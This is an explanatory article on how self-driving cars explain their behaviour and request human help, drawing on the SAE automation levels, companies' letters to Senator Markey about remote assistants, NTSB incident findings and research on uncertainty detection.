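# How self-driving cars explain their behaviour and ask people for help

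## Who is driving, who is asked for help, and what has to be explained

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that can drive it without a human at the wheel. In 2020 the company Waymo began offering taxi rides with nobody in the driver's seat. Such cars handle most situations on the road by themselves. Occasionally one encounters a situation it can't resolve alone, and somebody has to find out what is going on. This could be the person in the driver's seat if there is one, a passenger, or a worker in an office that may be hundreds of miles away.

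Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying one passenger along a street with two lanes in each direction when its cameras pick up a row of orange cones. The first cone stands on the lane line and the next few stand further into the lane. A crew may have started to close the lane, or reopened it and left some cones behind. No sign or worker is in view. The car can drive on, but that is dangerous if there is a trench further along. It can also slow down and wait to see what other traffic does, stop, or ask a person elsewhere, who looks at the street through the car's cameras. Whichever it does, it can tell the passenger or stay silent.

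The right choice depends partly on who has to resolve the problem, and that differs between cars that look similar from the outside.

### Who has to respond

Most of the vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), a document from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter much for the cones.

The levels are based on a definition of the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task includes steering round the cones but excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, such as giving up on the trip because of the cones.

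At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the human is still driving and has to watch the road and step in at once when something goes wrong, with or without a warning. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a Level 2 system, despite its name, so the driver has to notice if it misinterprets traffic cones.

At Level 3, the automated driving system performs the whole dynamic driving task. The person in the driver's seat no longer has to supervise, but must still be able to respond to an alert. SAE International calls this alert a request to intervene, while researchers more often call it a takeover request. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert to give the person time to get ready. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams until January 2026.

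At Level 4 the system must deal with trouble itself, and everyone on board is a passenger, though a car with a steering wheel may still prompt someone to take over. The web page *Driving Automation Definitions* says that a person in a Level 3 car has to drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety", and a person in a Level 4 car "in order to reach your destination". Ignoring the prompt at Level 4 delays the trip, but ignoring it at Level 3 leaves the car without the human it was relying on, and the car may then stop automatically in its own path as a last resort. The newest edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has moved towards similar language, and its short description of Level 4 says that human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk".

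These roles describe what designers expect people to do, which may differ from what people actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. People also do not reliably know which role they have. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, point out that SAE International wrote its levels for experts, and that consumers find only the two extremes clear. They cite an earlier finding that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car had entered the European market. Their own new data come mainly from a workshop with seven experts, so the older survey is the stronger evidence. If such confusion is common, some takeover requests will reach people who do not realise that they have a duty to answer.

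### Where the system reaches its limits

The operational design domain is the set of conditions that a system's makers designed it for, such as certain roads or districts, certain weather, daylight only or slow traffic only. A car can need help even inside this domain. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks within its domain and cannot find a way round them. The taxi at the cones may be in the same position, on a street its makers approved and in weather they planned for.

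It can also be hard to tell where the domain ends. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. The system can handle a short stretch of worn paint by using its map or following the car ahead, but it issues a takeover request if the lines stay hidden for longer. The system therefore has to determine when the problem is no longer temporary.

When a trip cannot or should not go on, a Level 4 system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop where it is, pull out of the traffic, or even drive itself back to its depot first. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a blog post on the ambiguity of the term. In the cones example, a car that pauses for half a minute while it waits for an answer has stopped, but its trip is not over, so on SAE International's wording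 it has arguably not reached a minimal risk condition. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, instead says that circumstances beyond the system's design capabilities lead the car to a minimal risk condition and can also trigger a request for remote help.

"Minimal risk" also refers to the risk of a crash, but a stationary car can do harm without crashing. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis halted at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin, Texas, reportedly blocked an emergency medical vehicle heading to a fatal shooting. The collection cannot show how often stops cause trouble, because uneventful stops do not make the news. The cases do show that "if in doubt, stop" is not a complete policy, and that a car waiting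 at some cones has a reason to get an answer soon.

### Advising a car and driving it from afar

SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car, in response to a particular event, so that the car can continue its trip. The automated driving system keeps performing the entire dynamic driving task. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In the standard's roadworks example, the assistant supplies a new path and the car drives it.

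In remote driving, a distant person performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, for instance by steering and braking over a network link, and can overrule the automated driving system. Many people call this "teleoperation", but SAE International avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, does not use it either.

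The distinction between driving and assisting is clear at the extremes and less so in between. Planning a manoeuvre is on SAE International's list of driving subtasks, but a person who draws a path around the cones counts as an assistant. The reasoning seems to be that the system still has to follow the path itself, watching for obstacles and braking when it needs to. A worker who draws nothing, but watches the car creep past the cones with a finger on a stop button, is driving remotely under the definition from the British standards body, BSI (2023), which includes monitoring the road in order to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. SAE International's text probably leads to the same answer, because watching the road is one of its driving subtasks, but readers have to infer this. In European Union law, according to the French transport ministry's DGITM (2024), Regulation 2022/1426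 provides for a "remote intervention operator" who may carry out certain tasks from outside the vehicle but must not drive it.

Latency is one practical reason to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. It is the time a message or picture takes to travel between the car and the remote workstation, excluding the time the human spends thinking. A remote driver who brakes for a pedestrian is reacting to a slightly outdated view of the street. An assistant answering a question about a stationary car can tolerate more delay, but the scene may still change before the answer arrives, for example if a worker picks up the cones.

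### What to tell whom

A car's message can describe the situation, ask someone to make a decision or take control, or give a reason for what the car is doing. It can go to the person in the driver's seat, a passenger or a remote assistant. The table gives invented examples of messages about the cones. The first row replaces the taxi with a Level 3 car on the same street, because the taxi has nobody at the wheel.

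| Recipient | Describing the situation | Asking for a decision or for control | Giving a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | "Cones ahead." | "Take over now." | "Lane may be closed." |
| Passenger | "Stopping for traffic cones." | Nothing | "The lane may be closed. A remote assistant is checking." |
| Remote assistant | "Stopped in right lane. Cones partly across it. No sign or worker detected." (with live camera views) | "Do the cones close the right lane? Yes / No / Cannot tell. If No, the car will continue in this lane." | "The cones fit neither an open lane nor a fully closed one." |

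The person in the driver's seat may have only seconds to respond, so the car has to make its request first and keep everything else short. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that machines in general give brief cues when time is critical and fuller reasons when people are planning or very uncertain.

The passenger has no part in the driving, so it would be a mistake for the passenger's screen to show a question such as "Is this lane closed?" Even if the passenger knew the answer, the question would suggest a responsibility that he or she does not have. It would be more useful to assure the passenger, possibly through a human voice, that the stop is deliberate and that somebody is dealing with it. BSI's definition of remote assistance allows for support and information for the vehicle's occupants, whereas SAE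 International's covers only advice to the vehicle.

The remote assistant needs the most description because they have seen nothing of the street before the request arrives. The form of the question also matters. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a driverless Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026 and sent its remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The prompt is worded as a question about the scene and doesn't mention what the car will do with the answer. The invented question about the cones therefore states the consequence of a "No" and offers "Cannot tell" so that an unsure assistant does not have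 to guess.

The same person can move between rows of the table during a trip. Someone who drives to the motorway, switches on a Level 4 feature there and takes the wheel again at the exit is a driver, then a passenger, then a driver again. Messages have to fit the person's role at that moment.

### What would make a message good

Three further terms describe what a message should achieve. The first, situation awareness, is a person's grasp of what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. A driver who looks up from a phone has it once they see the cones, realise that the lane ends there and expect the van alongside to leave no room to merge. Li and colleagues take these three parts from a framework by the engineer Mica Endsley and match them to what a machine can disclose: its current state, its reasoning and its plans. They add that disclosure does not guarantee awareness,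 which also depends on timing, attention and what else the person is doing.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is, so that people neither over-rely on it nor reject it. A rider with calibrated trust relaxes on streets where the car seldom makes mistakes, and is readier to press the help button near roadworks if the car often handles them badly. A message can therefore fail by being too reassuring. If "A remote assistant is checking" makes a rider feel safe, whether that is good depends on how well remote assistants check.

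A faithful explanation states what actually caused the system's decision, while an unfaithful one may offer only a plausible reason. If a car brakes because its software has mistaken a cone for a child, "Stopping for a pedestrian" is a faithful explanation even though there is no pedestrian. "Stopping for roadworks" sounds sensible but is unfaithful. The faithful message will puzzle the passenger, but an engineer could use it to find the fault. Faithfulness is harder to achieve with vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and text and produce both words and driving actions, because a fluent sentence from such a model may not describe what caused the car to brake.

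### What the evidence can show

Companies' own accounts are often the only source on how a question reaches a remote assistant and what the assistant may do about it, but each company chooses what to disclose. Tests of algorithms can compare methods on thousands of identical scenes, but recorded traffic cannot react to a different decision, and a high score does not show that any human understood the message. Experiments with people can test understanding by changing the wording for one group and keeping everything else the same, but the volunteers usually know that they are in no danger. Investigations deal with real danger and can recover details that nobody would otherwise publish. For example, the NTSB established the prompt, the reply, and that the person who replied was in Novi, Michigan. But investigations start from cases that went wrong, and nobody can calculate an error rate from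 one wrong answer without knowing how many similar questions remote assistants answered correctly.

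## How driverless cars ask remote staff for help, by the companies' own account

Waymo explains its remote assistance with almost the same example as the taxi at the cones. *Fleet response*, a Waymo blog post from 2024, describes a car that comes to roadworks where an odd arrangement of cones might shift a lane or close it. The car asks a person which lane the cones close. Much of the rest of what outsiders know comes from companies' letters to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent questions about remote staff to seven companies, and all seven replied. The first replies, from Waymo and the driverless-truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), are dated 17 February. Tesla's came last, in late March. Policy, legal and operations executives signed the replies, so they are better evidence of how each company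 intends its system to work than of how well it works.

### One request, from the cones to the answer

Waymo's automated driving system contacts remote staff when it encounters something ambiguous. Waymo says in its letter that the system may also do this when it could confidently carry on. Nobody watches a vehicle and waits for it to get into difficulty.

Software then matches the request with an available assistant certified to handle that type. The simplest requests are to check whether somebody is still in the car or has left it dirty, and the hardest involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each assistant's account gives access only to the tools they have qualified to use.

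The assistant must now work out what is happening in a street they have never seen. Waymo provides live pictures from the car's exterior cameras, a 3D image of what the software has detected, and a way to rewind the video. Rewinding could help if, say, a lorry has just pulled in and hidden half the cones. An assistant who compares the 3D image with the video may notice a cone that the software has not detected.

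The assistant can answer by telling the car which lane is closed and leaving it to find its own way past, or by asking it to use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, the assistant proposes a path. In one of Waymo's illustrations, a car on a narrow street has to make room for a truck, and the assistant guides it towards a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally stay out of.

Meanwhile, the car keeps driving or waiting and continues to use its sensors. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. At the cones, that might happen because the van in front drives through. The claim is plausible, but the requests that people do answer are the ones the car did not resolve with a few more seconds of looking, so the human answer probably matters a good deal in those cases.

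A car sometimes has to wait for an assistant to deal with its request before it moves. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that this happens when a car asks for confirmation at a dark traffic light, and that some cars were left standing at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco because requests piled up.

When the answer arrives, the car checks it against what its sensors now show. In a video Waymo cites, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road is clear, the car reverses to make space, the assistant suggests that it rejoin the road, and it does. The car can also reject a suggestion, or stop. After a stop, it may set off again by itself, or a roadside crew may have to drive it away. Waymo says it checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths, but gives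 no figure for how often they do so on the road.

### What other companies' assistants can do

Motional, another robotaxi developer, has the car do more of the planning. The car comes to a safe stop and sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest a different one. Motional's letter gives the example of two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area, where the car would otherwise wait for the traffic to clear. At an emergency scene or another unusual place, the assistant may also direct the car to move or stop while somebody assesses the situation.

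When the car proposes a plan, the remote assistant knows what a "yes" will lead to, which the prompt in the Austin school bus case did not make clear. But a busy assistant may be tempted to approve whatever the car suggests. Motional does not report the share of plans that assistants turn down, which would help show whether this happens.

At May Mobility, which works with transit agencies and ride-hailing companies, the assistant mostly gives permission. The car proposes a manoeuvre that may fall outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", and the assistant approves it or suggests another. The car must then validate the choice itself, and can reject, adjust or delay it. This differs from the question about the cones, because a car may have detected every object in the street correctly and still need someone to authorise an exception to its usual rules.

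Zoox calls its service TeleGuidance and its assistants "tacticians". A tactician can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see what the car plans to do next. The tactician assesses the scene or suggests a path, and the software decides whether and how to use the input. Zoox's job advertisement *Senior/Staff Motion Planning Engineer, Teleguidance* describes this input as "human sensor" data that the planning software combines with other sensor data in real time. This description is helpful for an outsider because it presents the person's answer as one more measurement of the street, which can be wrong or out of date.

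Aurora and Nuro give less detail. An Aurora truck sends a trigger when it meets something like an unusual road closure, and a specialist replies with information or advice. If nobody replies, the truck is supposed to do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Interiano compares the specialist's job to the help that dispatchers give human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because, it says, they follow a whole flight, while its own staff answer one question and return to the pool. Nuro describes only "limited, structured input", which its car overrides if the input could create a risk.

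All of these companies write that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles.

### When a remote worker can move the car

Tesla has run a driverless taxi service in Austin since June 2025, with remote assistants there and in Palo Alto, California. The assistants can talk to riders, lock and unlock doors, restart systems, change the destination, and move a car a short distance forwards or backwards. According to Tesla's letter, they can also take direct control once every other option has failed. They can take over only at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla describes a stricter rule under which direct control can start only when the car is stationary. The automated driving system has to grant access, and the software checks the connection and the condition of the vehicle before it accepts commands.

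Tesla allows this so that a car stuck in a bad place can move without waiting for a firefighter or a Tesla employee to reach it. Even when it is slow and brief, this is remote driving under SAE International's definition. Tesla more or less concedes this when it writes that nobody drives its cars remotely "under normal operations".

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If one of its cars stops on a fast road in the lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained assistant in the United States can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the traffic. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo also writes that no human can start driving its cars remotely, but it does not explain who watches for obstacles while the car creeps. If the assistant does, this is remote driving, and Waymo's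 claim is not quite right.

### How long an answer takes

Markey asked the companies how long a human takes to start dealing with a car's request, and how long the car then takes to carry out the human's input. Most of the figures they gave were for latency alone. The figures in the table come from the letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on the replies, which also draws on follow-up correspondence.

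| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 milliseconds (median) | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 milliseconds (median) | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to assistant, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |
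| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Motional's two figures probably differ because the car sends video and the assistant sends back something much smaller.

When a Waymo request goes to the Philippines, the picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the assistant, and the answer takes about as long to return. The request also has to reach somebody who is free, who then has to look at the scene, understand it and enter a reply. Waymo says the whole process takes "a matter of seconds" on average but does not give a number. If the average were ten seconds, the half-second of network delay would be a twentieth of it, and handling the request in Michigan would shorten the process by only a fifth of a second. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 11 metres every second, so whether the assistant's picture is still accurate when the answer arrives depends mostly on the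 human part of the delay. The average also doesn't show the slowest answers, which are the most likely to leave a car blocking a street.

Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car suddenly gets into danger. It cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. The companies answer that they do not rely on remote assistants to prevent collisions. Zoox adds that its car would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with what is actually on the road. The companies have the better argument about latency when a car is stopped at traffic cones, but that argument does not cover Tesla, whose remote staff may drive the car and which published no latency figures.

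Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo writes that the route through the network affects latency much more than physical distance does, and that its US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that Waymo's own reported latency is two-thirds higher overseas than in the US. Both points are correct, but they matter little if the whole exchange takes several seconds.

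Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all say that their cars can bring themselves to a safe state if the connection fails altogether. Markey's office takes this kind of fallback as a sign that the cars depend on remote staff. The service does seem to depend on them, since a car that pulls over stops carrying its passenger. But it doesn't follow that the car is unsafe without a connection, unless it loses contact somewhere it cannot pull over without advice.

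### The people who answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post that accompanied its letter, reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. By October the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), a post on a blog about driverless cars. The February ratio may therefore be out of date. With the same 70 assistants, there would now be one for roughly every 60 cars, but Waymo adjusts its staffing to the number of requests.

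A post on the website Human Progress, *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), treats the ratio of agents to cars as hard evidence that robotaxis are not just remote-controlled cars. The ratio is good evidence of this, because 70 people cannot continuously drive thousands of vehicles. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* also calls the figure an important clue to how often cars contact a human, but it is much weaker evidence of that.

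Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars drove about four million miles in that time. If each request took half a minute, staff working without a pause could handle about one request for every three miles of driving. Waymo has to keep people in reserve for busy periods, so the same staffing would be consistent with one request every five miles or one every fifty.

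Comparisons with China are also difficult because the remote operator's job can differ. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, and have since loosened the rule. Looking after three particular cars is a different job from answering the next question in a shared queue.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Those in the Philippines need a local driving licence and a certain level of English, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. A team in the United States handles the most complex work, including collisions and contact with the police. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, and that no other company in the inquiry uses assistants abroad. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends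 use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican representative, shares Democrats' concern. In August the trucking company Bot Auto committed to using assistants based in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*). But being in the country is not enough to prevent mistakes, since the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan.

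Working conditions and training vary widely. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's assistants work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days. Waymo certifies people for each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. Both Waymo and Motional measure how quickly and how well their assistants handle requests. Measuring speed is understandable when a car may be blocking traffic, but it could discourage assistants from rewinding the video again.

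### What the companies kept back

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars ask for help. Markey had suggested counting sessions per mile or per trip, and had also asked what proportion of sessions led to a change in the car's driving plan because of the human's input. Waymo replied that this information was a trade secret and that the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how its system performs. It said requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but gave no figure for any year. May Mobility argued that companies count differently and that comparisons could mislead. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". Nuro withheld details, citing security, privacy and commercial confidentiality. Tesla did not answer this question or those about latency, past incidents and internal policies, citing trade secrets in general terms.

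Motional came closest to an answer. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual static obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. Motional attributes the change to better lane changing and avoidance, but it did not publish the total number of interactions. That total would have fallen by almost nine-tenths if the number of interactions about everything else had stayed constant, or risen about fifteenfold if the number about obstacles had. A fall is closer to Motional's explanation, but the percentages alone cannot confirm it.

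The companies were hardly more forthcoming about mistakes. Markey asked for every recorded crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had had no such crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, although May Mobility also pointed to the incident data that federal regulators publish. Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the truck, which does not answer the question, because bad advice can also contribute to a crash. Zoox referred to its public crash reports, which it says would mention any part TeleGuidance had played.

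California's utilities regulator collects counts of stops lasting two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports, and argues that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that remote help was necessary.

There is a reasonable case against judging cars by how rarely they ask for help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, warns that pressure to reduce requests can make cars less safe. Koopman (2025) explains in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a car that does not recognise its own confusion will not ask for help. A low rate of requests could therefore come from a very capable car or an overconfident one.

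Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the remote centre in Arizona of Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo. When it came out that Cruise's cars needed frequent human help, people treated the news as something of a scandal. Koopman thinks they were wrong to, since other companies also rely on such help, and for good reason. The episode gives companies another reason not to be the first to publish how often their cars need help. But if a rate alone is easy to misread, the remedy is to publish more figures with it, such as how many requests a human answered, how many answers changed the car's plan and how many turned out to be wrong.

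### The industry's guidance and the audit of Waymo

Several companies that say their staff only assist refer to the best practice that AVSC published in November 2023. Aurora, a member of the consortium, says it led the effort to write the definitions. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes a process in which the car collects data, a trigger indicates that it needs assistance, and the remote assistant responds. In the document's main example, construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the car may not normally drive. The assistant looks at the camera images and confirms that the car may follow the lines.

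The guidance separates remote assistance from remote driving, dispatching, remote monitoring and customer support, even if one person does several of these jobs. It classes remote assistance as not safety-critical, which means the assistant has no duty to notice a danger and intervene, and the car remains fully responsible for driving safely.

Others are beginning to use the document. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal within the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations, would add a reference to it. The proposal describes remote help as support for a system that continues to perform the entire dynamic driving task. In August 2026, AVSC (2026) added a companion best practice on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

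Waymo had TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, check its programme against the 2023 document. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its training and working practices, watched operations during a visit of several days, and confirmed that they followed the best practice. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors also considered whether the work was remote assistance rather than remote driving.

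The audit is better evidence than the company's word alone, though the public account of it is Waymo's own summary. It measured Waymo against guidance from the industry, which a company can follow closely even if some of its assistants misread what they see. Waymo's announcement gives no error rate, and it came out about two months before the Austin school bus incident.

### Whether advice is part of driving

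At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the car is always in charge of the dynamic driving task and that a remote assistant's guidance is just one additional input. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input. For decades, computers in ordinary cars have combined the pedal's position with other signals to set the torque sent to the wheels, yet nobody doubts that the person pressing the pedal is driving. He also notes that one party can be in charge of a task while another does part of it.

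Koopman's best example is a real incident in San Francisco, where a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap involving a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman argues that we would normally call whoever decides to enter a junction on red the driver, and that it is hard to say what the assistant was doing if not driving. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he simplifies the problem further with an imaginary shuttle on a fixed route, whose only driving task is stopping and going at traffic lights. If the shuttle acted on a person's report of the light's colour, that person would have made the only driving decision.

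The companies say the car steers, brakes and watches the road throughout, and may refuse the assistant's suggestions. SAE International's standard mostly supports them on the definition, since it gives the answer about the empty bag as an example of remote assistance. Koopman can point out that the standard also treats recognising what is on the road as part of the dynamic driving task, so it seems to support both sides, but the specific example is hard to dispute.

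He is less convincing when he suggests that a Waymo car might count as a Level 2 vehicle for the few tens of seconds when it asks for help, because Waymo's assistants do not supervise the road as a Level 2 driver must.

Even if remote assistants do not "drive" the cars, they may still affect safety. Much depends on what the car can check. If an assistant draws a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait, as it does in Waymo's video. But if the car asks whether a light is green or a school bus has its signals on because its software cannot reliably tell, it has much less to check the answer against. The safeguard that all seven companies describe therefore probably works well against advice that would make the car hit something, but offers little protection from a wrong answer to a question the car could not settle itself.

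Markey's office uses the Austin case to question the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the case does show that a car can act on a wrong answer.

Koopman once told AutoVision News that the AVSC document was useful and timely, and that frequent requests might be a concern for a company's costs but not for safety. By 2026 his emphasis had changed. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he strongly disagrees with any suggestion that remote assistants have no role in safety. He traces that suggestion to the AVSC guidance and calls the companies' letters to Markey "really problematic" for implying it.

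In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman would replace the choice between "assistant" and "driver" with a longer list of roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. People in each of these roles can affect safety. A person who tells a car that a light is green would be a decision-maker, but not necessarily an operator. That term fits the red-light case better than "assistant" or "driver", and it would let a regulator set requirements for people who make such decisions without treating them as drivers.

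Yoshida points out in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that it is still unclear who would be legally responsible if a remote assistant's bad advice ended in a crash. Koopman does not want companies to blame individual assistants, who may work far from the crash and are easy to replace. Markey has asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate the companies' practices. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he is also preparing legislation to regulate remote assistance.

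## How a driving system decides that it should ask: methods tested in simulation and on recorded data

A car that cannot interpret some cones can always stop. Tandon and colleagues argue that this default relies on other road users being able to adapt to a stationary car. Other road users often can, but during severe weather in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution, partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and stayed there until police officers moved them.

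Tandon and colleagues also point out that somebody who knows the answer is often standing beside the car. A road worker knows whether there is a trench behind the cones, while a remote assistant may be unable to see it. Police officers can overrule a traffic light, and road workers can wave cars into a lane that the markings forbid. Yet in several of their cases, officers could not get a stopped car to move without first contacting its remote staff.

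To use this help, the car has to work out what the person wants and whether they have the authority to direct traffic. One system that Tandon and colleagues cite read traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. They propose that the software estimate how certain it is of the gesture and of the person's authority, and use both estimates when it plans. But the incidents they describe don't show that a car obeying people at the roadside would do less harm than one that stops.

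### Turning an instruction into a path

Tandon and colleagues cite *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026), which tests whether spoken-style instructions can change a planned path. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt of OpenEMMA, an open-source model that predicts a car's path from camera images and its recent motion. The instructions came from *doScenes* (2024), a dataset in which annotators looked at recorded drives and wrote what they would have told a taxi driver to produce the movement they saw. The researchers then measured the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver had taken.

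Across 849 scenes, the mean error was 6,201 metres without an instruction and 79 metres with one, a reduction of 98.7%. Both figures are implausibly large for a few seconds of driving because, in roughly twenty scenes, the model placed the car far outside its surroundings, often when it should have stood still. Without those scenes, the mean error was 2.88 metres with no instruction and 2.93 metres with one, so instructions made the path very slightly worse on average.

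Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 5.1%, but they got it by picking the best-performing instruction for each scene afterwards. The model's output varies from run to run, so the best of several attempts would tend to beat a single attempt even if the wording made no difference. The breakdown by wording is more informative. Instructions of up to four words raised the error from 3.00 to 3.32 metres, while those that mentioned a moving object, such as "Follow the yellow car", lowered it from 2.83 to 2.76. In one scene, "Go straight when the stoplight turns green" corrected a predicted left turn into oncoming traffic. Each clip took about 20 minutes to process, which is far too slow for use in a car.

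Models trained on such instructions do much better. In a 2026 competition on the same dataset, teams had to predict six seconds of driving. The organisers' baselines had an average error of 7.11 metres using past motion alone and 7.20 metres with instructions added. *A DVDrive Approach for doScenes Instructed Driving Challenge* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which reduced the error to 2.09 metres. The runner-up managed 2.68 metres. Fu and colleagues trained their model on the instructions but also changed how it processes its camera views. They don't report how the trained model performs without instructions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the instructions.

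The instructions in *doScenes* are mostly about where to go, not how fast or in what style, and the people who wrote them already knew what the driver had done. A real bystander may be wrong, or may say "go round the van" when there are two vans. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their model produces a path even when the instruction is unsafe or impossible.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the opposite approach and has the car check every request with the passenger. A language model restates the request as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and the driving software acts only after the passenger confirms it. This step is reasonable for a passenger who wants a gentler ride, but a firefighter telling the car to get out of the way shouldn't have to answer a follow-up question. The car has to detect its own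 uncertainty in order to ask only when it needs to.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

The hardest errors to catch are confident mistakes, where the software assigns a high probability to a wrong decision. Several methods can detect errors, but all of them can miss these.

One method is to train several models and check whether they agree. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained a group of neural networks on different random samples of the same simulated drives. Each network rates a planned path by how likely an expert driver would be to take it. The networks' ratings differ more on unfamiliar roads than on familiar ones. The software measures this disagreement as the variance of the logarithm of the ratings, and asks an expert for help when the variance exceeds a threshold.

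Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on features that the town lacked, such as roundabouts and hills. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and checked the readings from four seconds earlier. The disagreement gave a useful warning of the crash, unlike a single model's own rating. Using the disagreement to choose more cautious paths gave a success rate of 42% at roundabouts, compared with 20% for the best earlier method. The car still failed more often than it succeeded, so they added the option of asking.

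Models that learnt from the same drives can also make the same mistake. If the cones in all those drives stood along the kerb, every model may rate driving straight on as normal even when cones close the lane, and the models will agree with one another. Training several models also makes a system significantly more expensive to deploy, according to *Mimir* (2025), which presents a driving model with its own way of estimating uncertainty.

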